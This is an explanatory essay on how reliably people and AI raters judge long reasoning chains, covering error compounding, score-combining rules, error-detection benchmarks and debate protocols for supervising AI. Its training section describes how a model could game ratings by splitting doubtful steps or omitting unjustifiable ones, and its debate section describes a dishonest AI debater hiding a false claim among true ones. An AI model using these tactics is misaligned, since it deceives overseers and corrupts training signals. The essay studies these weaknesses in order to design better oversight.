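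A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its verdict, so Sun and colleagues also changed the answers. They took flawed solutions that four openly available models had accepted and added one to the final number, without changing the reasoning. Between 50 and 87 percent of the verdicts flipped, depending on the model. The models had therefore accepted the bad reasoning partly because the answer was right.

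These results probably overstate how often models miss an ordinary mistake. A solution with its lines in the wrong order may contain no false statement. A grader could reasonably forgive a missing step that is easy to supply, and people were also close to chance at spotting missing steps. The problems were mostly short, so the study doesn't show whether longer solutions get more inflated grades.

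The people rejected 17 percent of the sound solutions and accepted 20 to 26 percent of the flawed ones. At those rates, they would accept more solutions than were sound if fewer than about 54 percent were sound, and too few if more than about 60 percent were. The share of sound solutions is more likely to fall below that range when the chains are long. People could therefore overrate long rationales and underrate short ones without any mistake in combining probabilities, provided that their error rates stayed the same.

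#### Knowing the author

Raters may also know who wrote the argument. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* (2021), nine mathematicians judged arguments that supposedly came from either a colleague or a student. Most accepted an argument when they thought a colleague had written it and were more critical of the same argument from a student. Six of Weber's eight mathematicians likewise said they would check a colleague's proof differently from a student's. One said he would assume the steps in a colleague's proof were probably correct and work hard to justify them.

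An author's record can help raters correct their estimates. A rater who knows that only 36 percent of a model's twenty-step solutions have turned out sound can start from that figure and adjust it after reading, without having to combine doubts about twenty separate steps. But someone must have checked earlier solutions thoroughly and told the rater the results. Without such a record, a model's good reputation may only make the rater more willing to repair its arguments.

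### What such ratings would reward in training

Developers can use ratings of rationales to train a model to write the kind of reasoning that scores well. If raters judge a chain by how sound each step looks, training rewards steps that look sound, even when the chain as a whole is unsound. This argument is about incentives, and the size of the effect in practice depends on the raters and the training method.

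Overrating does harm when it raises the scores of some rationales more than others. Training often works by comparing several rationales for the same problem and reinforcing the better ones. If raters give every rationale 20 points too many, the order stays the same, and so does what the model learns.

Suppose a model can solve a problem either in five steps that are each 95 percent likely to be right or in twenty steps that are each 97 percent likely to be right. The short solution is sound 77 percent of the time and the long one 54 percent. A rater who scores each solution by its typical step gives the short one 95 and the long one 97, which teaches the model to prefer the solution that fails more often. A rater who treats each accepted step as certain gives both solutions almost the same high rating, which teaches the model hardly anything.

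A model could also raise its rating by spreading one large doubt over many small steps. A step with a 60 percent chance of being right looks weak. Splitting it into ten steps at 95 percent each makes it no stronger, since 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.60, but a rater who goes by the typical step now gives it 95 percent. Writing out the details is usually good because the rater can check each step for the mistake, but it only helps if the mistake is visible in one of them.

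Faults that don't show in any single line would be the hardest for training to remove. Suppose that of 100 rationales, 36 are sound, 32 have a fault that raters always notice, and 32 have a fault that they never notice. Raters accept 68. Training then eliminates the noticeable faults, and raters accept all 100. The model may have replaced the 32 rationales that raters had rejected with sound ones, ones with hidden faults, or a mix, so anywhere from 36 to 68 percent could now be sound, and the ratings would be the same in every case.

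Omissions are a likely kind of hidden fault. People in the study by Sun and colleagues did about as well as chance when a step was missing, and the most serious gap in the Kepler proof was an argument that stopped too soon. A model that left out the steps it couldn't justify would give raters fewer false statements to find.

If a model used as the rater solves the problem itself and accepts flawed reasoning whenever the answer matches its own, its rating of the reasoning is largely a second rating of the answer. Sun and colleagues suspect that models grade this way because their training rewarded right answers, though they didn't test that explanation. If they are right, training another model on these ratings would likewise reward right answers regardless of how they were reached.

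## What checking the steps can establish

A rater can judge each step of a rationale separately and then combine the results, rather than giving the whole rationale one verdict. With this *step-by-step rating*, the rater doesn't have to judge by feel what many small doubts add up to. But the rater's own mistakes also compound, so a checking method that works well for one step can work badly for a hundred.

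### Misses and false alarms

Suppose again that a rater catches four in five wrong steps and never rejects a correct one. If each step independently has a 95 percent chance of being correct, a chain that this rater accepts has an 81 percent chance of being entirely correct if it has twenty steps, but only a 35 percent chance if it has a hundred. To raise that 35 percent to 95 percent, the rater could miss only about one in 100 wrong steps.

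Real raters also fault steps that are right. Let $p$ be the step reliability, $c$ the chance of catching a wrong step and $f$ the chance of faulting a right one. If the rater rejects any chain with a faulted step, then for $n$ steps

$$P(\text{accepted} \mid \text{sound}) = (1-f)^n,$$

$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{accepted}) = \left[\frac{p(1-f)}{p(1-f) + (1-p)(1-c)}\right]^n.$$

With $f$ at 2 percent, the rater accepts a fully correct twenty-step chain with probability 0.98²⁰, or 0.67. It rejects the other third of such chains, and 87 percent of fully correct chains with 100 steps. These rejections don't make the accepted chains more reliable, since an accepted twenty-step chain is still fully correct only 81 percent of the time. Out of 100 twenty-step chains, about 36 are fully correct, and the rater accepts 24 of them along with 6 faulty ones.

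Adding a second rater with the same error rates reduces one problem but worsens the other. The figures below assume that the two raters make mistakes independently.

| Rule for rejecting a twenty-step chain | Accepted chains that are sound | Sound chains rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One rater faults a step | 81% | 33% |
| Either of two raters faults a step | 96% | 55% |
| Both raters fault the same step | 69% | 1% |

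A better response to a faulted step is to check it again. The single rater faults an average of only 1.2 steps per twenty-step chain, so rechecking those steps carefully takes little work and can save sound chains from being rejected. It doesn't catch the wrong steps that the rater passed. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which presents a tool for finding errors in long rationales, gives a similar reason for preferring false alarms to misses. A false alarm means some extra checking within a short list of suspect steps, while a miss either misleads readers or forces them to search the whole text.

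If a rater has time to verify only three of the twenty steps and becomes certain of them, the other seventeen are still each 95 percent likely to be right. The chance that the whole chain is right is then 0.95¹⁷, or 42 percent, barely better than the 36 percent before any checking. Reaching 90 percent would take eighteen verified steps.

Spot checks help much more when most of the doubt is in a few steps and the rater knows which ones. If seventeen routine steps are each 99.5 percent likely to be right, and three difficult steps are each 70 percent likely, the whole chain has a 31 percent chance of being right. Confirming that the three difficult steps are right raises that to 92 percent.

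### Combining the scores

Many raters, especially models, give each step a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. Someone then has to combine the scores into one number for the chain, usually by taking their product, minimum or mean.

| Scores for twenty steps | Product | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| One at 0.5, the rest at 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.5 | 0.97 |
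| One at 0, the rest at 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.94 |

The rules even rank the chains differently. The first chain scores higher than the second under the minimum, but lower under the product and the mean.

The minimum depends only on the weakest step, so it doesn't account for the length of the chain. Fischhoff's more careful subjects made a similar mistake when they gave higher estimates to sets of evenly matched spinners. The mean doesn't account for length either, and high scores on good steps can hide a bad one. In the last row, the mean is 0.94 even though the chain certainly contains an error.

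The product of the step scores accounts for both length and weak steps, but its accuracy depends on those scores, and it counts doubt shared by several steps more than once. It also penalises a chain for errors in steps the conclusion doesn't need and for errors the model later fixes. In *When the Chain Breaks*, annotators also marked such errors because they are common in long rationales and an earlier dataset had left them out.

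If each step scores 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the product and the minimum are the same, and only the mean differs. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of figure for models answering 175 multiple-choice questions on American civil procedure. An automatic checker judged that, on average, 78 percent of the steps in each of GPT-4o's chains were free of error. Only 45 percent of the chains had the right answer and no faulty step. If errors were independent, only about 26 percent of chains of this length (5.6 steps on average) would be free of error, so the errors probably clustered in some chains.

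Developers often want to pick the best of several solutions to the same problem, and for that the scores only have to put the solutions in the right order. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), researchers at OpenAI multiplied the step scores to rank solutions to mathematics problems. Later work has often used the minimum. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) got better results than with the minimum by averaging the log-odds of the scores, $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, and converting the average back to a number between 0 and 1. (The printed formula leaves out the logarithm, but the rule's name, "mean logit", implies it.)

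That rule gives 0.95 to the first chain in the table and 0.99 to the second, although one of the second chain's steps is no better than a coin toss. So even though the rule ranks solutions well, its output isn't the probability that the reasoning is sound. It may work better than taking the minimum because step scores are noisy. With the minimum, a single mistakenly low step score gives a good solution a low score, and longer solutions have more chances to receive one.

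### How often raters find the faulty step

It matters both how often a checker misses wrong steps and how often it rejects right ones, but few studies measure both. Mishra and colleagues did so for their automatic checker, which used GPT-4o to look for several kinds of error in each step. People had already marked 120 chains, containing 537 steps, from four older models. The checker found 115 of the 132 steps that people considered wrong (87 percent) and passed 361 of the 405 they considered right (89 percent).

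These rates would be poor for long chains. If its false alarms are independent, a checker that faults 11 percent of correct steps rejects 44 percent of fully correct chains with five steps and 90 percent of those with twenty. Human checking was also slow, taking 30 to 60 minutes for a chain of four or five steps.

When Mishra and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Gemini 1.5 Flash and checked one model's chains again, the new checker still found 78 percent of the wrong steps, but it also faulted 79 percent of the right ones. Its verdicts therefore didn't help tell right steps from wrong ones. A detection rate is close to meaningless without a false-alarm rate, because a checker that faults every step will catch every error.

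#### Separate checks or a single reading

*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute* compared checking each step separately with reading the whole solution and pointing to the first mistake. It used ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, averaging 7.6 steps each, in which people had marked the first wrong step, if any. The F1 scores below, out of 100, fall when a model misses an error, identifies the wrong step or reports an error in a sound solution.

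| Model used as the rater | One reading | Majority of eight readings | Each step separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 76.8 | 79.3 |

Checking each step separately helped all three models. But it takes about as much computing as eight readings, and eight readings alone produced between half and three-quarters of the improvement, so part of the benefit comes from the extra computing. Doing both was better still and raised the best score to 82.8. The comparison doesn't test whether raters combine doubts correctly, since even the single reading had to locate an error instead of giving a general verdict.

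#### Agreement between people

For people, these studies mostly measure agreement. They use human labels as the answer key, so they can't show how often the humans are wrong. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

In a study by Mishra and colleagues, three of the annotators agreed on whether steps were wrong with an average kappa of 0.82, though this was measured on only ten chains. *GRACE* (2026) reports the same figure for 2,044 steps in 437 chains, where the question was whether each step was faithful to a text the model had been given. That level of agreement is impressive because the set consists of chains on which three model judges had disagreed. In the wider collection, those judges were unanimous on 79 percent of steps.

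Two people who agree on most individual steps can still disagree somewhere in most long chains. If a fifth of the steps are faulty, a kappa of 0.82 means that they agree on about 94 percent of steps. If their disagreements are independent from step to step, they agree on every step of a twenty-step chain only 31 percent of the time.

Some collections avoid this difficulty by leaving out the hard cases. *LSR-Ben* (2026), which covers logic and science, had three annotators look for the first wrong step in each chain and kept only the chains on which at least two agreed. This makes the labels more reliable, but a rater may score higher on the remaining chains than it would on unfiltered reasoning.

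Agreement also depends on how detailed the rater's judgment must be. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o sort the steps in 50 solutions to altered logic puzzles into categories such as "deductive failure". Its labels matched people's 71 percent of the time. When a model only compared final answers with a key, it agreed with people about 96 percent of the time. A model can correctly identify a step as wrong but put it in a different category than people do, so the 71 percent doesn't measure how often it detects errors.

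#### Marks for whole solutions

The gap between people and models looks wider in *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which collected 224 exam answers by high-school students. Four models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, graded the answers using a reference solution and a marking scheme. None matched the expert's mark exactly on more than 38 percent of answers. A second human marker regraded 50 of the answers, matched the expert on 82 percent of them, and never differed by two points or more. The models differed by that much on 26 to 49 percent of answers.

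These are marks for whole solutions, so a model could find every error and still take off the wrong number of points. But Mao and colleagues also examined the 64 answers on which Gemini 3 Pro was at least two points off. In 26 of them, the model mainly misjudged how heavily to penalise an error, often giving partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there. In another 20, it tended to be too lenient about gaps in the logic.

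The models did better with solutions that other models had written to the same problems. Gemini 3 Pro's rate of exact agreement rose from 38 to 68 percent. The higher figure is more relevant to rating rationales, although those solutions imitated students' work and may differ from a model's ordinary reasoning.

#### Gaps between the steps

A missing step is hard to catch by checking the steps on the page, because each of them may be right. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on choosing the better of two answers, one of which contained a planted flaw. On 245 comparisons that had fooled at least one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best overall, choosing correctly 90 percent of the time. When the flaw was a missing qualification, it chose correctly only 59 percent of the time (guessing would give 50). On a separate set of hard comparisons,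 the two models that were best at noticing omissions were among the three worst overall.

A rater can look for gaps by checking whether each step follows from the earlier ones, as well as whether it is true. If a justification is missing, the rater can mark the step that needed it as a faulty inference. A missing qualification is harder to catch this way, because every inference may still look natural.

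### When no step looks wrong

The discussion so far has assumed that a careful enough rater could recognise a wrong step. But in some arguments, even an expert who knows the conclusion is false can't find the mistake. This matters for *debate*, a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for them to judge directly. One AI defends an answer by breaking it into smaller claims. Its opponent picks a claim to challenge, the first AI breaks that one down further, and the process continues until a person can judge the remaining claim. The person doesn't have to read the whole argument, but the opponent has to be able to locate the mistake.

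A dishonest debater can break a false answer into many claims, nearly all of them true, so that neither side can tell which one is false. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) credit Beth Barnes with describing this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after it arose in experiments.

Their example uses prime numbers. Suppose a debater insists that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two primes. The debater splits the integers from 2 up to the large number's square root into 1,000 ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Exactly 999 of these claims are true. A fast test can establish that the large number isn't prime, so both debaters know that one claim is false. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method can find them in a reasonable time if the number is large enough.

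Checking a sample of the claims hardly helps. Suppose a judge initially thinks an argument with 1,000 claims is equally likely to be sound or to contain one false claim. The judge checks 100 claims at random, and all are true. A flawed argument would pass this test 90 percent of the time, so the chance that the argument is flawed falls only from 50 to 47 percent.

Scoring every step and multiplying the scores doesn't help either. Each claim, taken alone, should be scored 0.999, and the product of 1,000 such scores is about 0.37. The number isn't prime, so the chance that all the claims are right is zero, but a rater who scores them one at a time without using that fact would miss this.

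#### Betting on the claims

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution, *prover-estimator debate*, the opponent no longer has to find the mistake. The prover breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the opponent, called the estimator, only gives a probability for each. The prover then chooses one of these claims and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim, and a human judges the last one. The prover earns more the further off the estimator's probability was, but only if she gets the direction right.

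In the prime-number example, the estimator can say at the start that the number probably isn't prime, and then give each range a 0.1 percent chance of containing a factor. The prover wants to expose a large error in these probabilities, but she doesn't know where the factor is either. She will almost certainly pick a range without one, where the estimator was off by only 0.001. She gets almost no reward, and the estimator never had to find the false claim.

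The main theorem guarantees that, for any prover strategy, there is an estimator that keeps the average reward for dishonest answers low and needs not much more computing power than the prover. The proof builds this estimator using the true answers, so it shows that a suitable estimator exists, but training still has to find one. The estimator's size also grows as $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of claims in each round. That factor is 64 for two claims but about 10¹⁸ for twenty, so the prover has to split a long argument a few pieces at a time.

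#### The stability condition

An honest prover also has to be able to win, and this requires the argument to be *stable*. Suppose that someone changes the answers to some of the smaller claims at random, and that no single answer changes with a probability above $\varepsilon$. The argument is $\rho$-stable if the answer to the main question then changes with a probability of at most $\rho\varepsilon$, for every $\varepsilon$. A small $\rho$ means that a few errors are unlikely to matter. (The first version of the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which left an error in the main theorem. The version of July 2026 corrects it.)

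A chain whose conclusion depends on every step is about as unstable as an argument can be. If we choose one of twenty steps at random and make it false, each step has only a 1/20 probability of changing, but the chain always fails, so $\rho$ is 20. For a chain of $n$ steps, $\rho$ is $n$. Repeatedly splitting the chain in half doesn't lower the total. Each split has a $\rho$ of 2, and a chain of 1,024 steps takes ten splits, which multiply to 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

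A weaker conclusion can be much more stable. In Adams and Levine's telephone survey, the conclusion that exactly 629 of 1,000 people are Democrats has a $\rho$ of 1,000. It would take at least 30 false reports to overturn the conclusion that at least 600 are Democrats, so its $\rho$ is 629/30, or about 21.

If a prover can find only unstable arguments for a true answer, the protocol rejects them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, since the protocol can't distinguish a sound unstable argument from an obfuscated one. Rejecting both protects the judge from false conclusions but may leave many true ones without support. How many depends on how often people and models can find stable arguments for what they know, which is still unknown.

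#### How many checks an argument needs

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimator's probabilities with a simpler rule. The first debater, Alice, lists the smaller claims and says which are true. The second, Bob, can win immediately by showing that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in those claims. Otherwise he picks a claim at random, favoring those that matter more, and the debate continues with that claim. If Alice's answer is false, Bob has at least a 1 in $\rho$ chance of picking a false claim in each round, even if he doesn't know which claims are false.

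In one example, Alice argues that most published papers support some statistical assumption by saying that two-thirds of them do. If in fact no majority does, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she counts as supporting. Each paper Bob picks at random from that group therefore gives him at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching an error, and eleven picks give him a 95 percent chance. But if Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, a single error could overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure.

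A long chain is like the second case. If one step among 1,000 is wrong and a rater has no clue which, the rater has to check 950 steps to have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

The new protocol works for the same kinds of argument as prover-estimator debate, but its guarantee holds for every question instead of on average. Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no protocol that uses human judgment only by asking questions can do much better. Any method that judges a chain of 1,000 separate steps correctly 95 percent of the time, whether or not the chain is sound, needs at least 900 checks in the worst case.

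These limits apply when a wrong step looks no different from a correct one. Most rationales are easier to check, because a reader can often see that a calculation is wrong or that a conclusion doesn't follow. When a reader can't, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking for more evidence instead of rereading the same steps. For example, a code reviewer who can't find a bug can ask for more tests, so that the case for the program no longer depends on any one test. A mathematical proof usually does depend on individual steps, so for proofs they suggest having a computer check every step in Lean, as Axiom did for the classification of finite simple groups.
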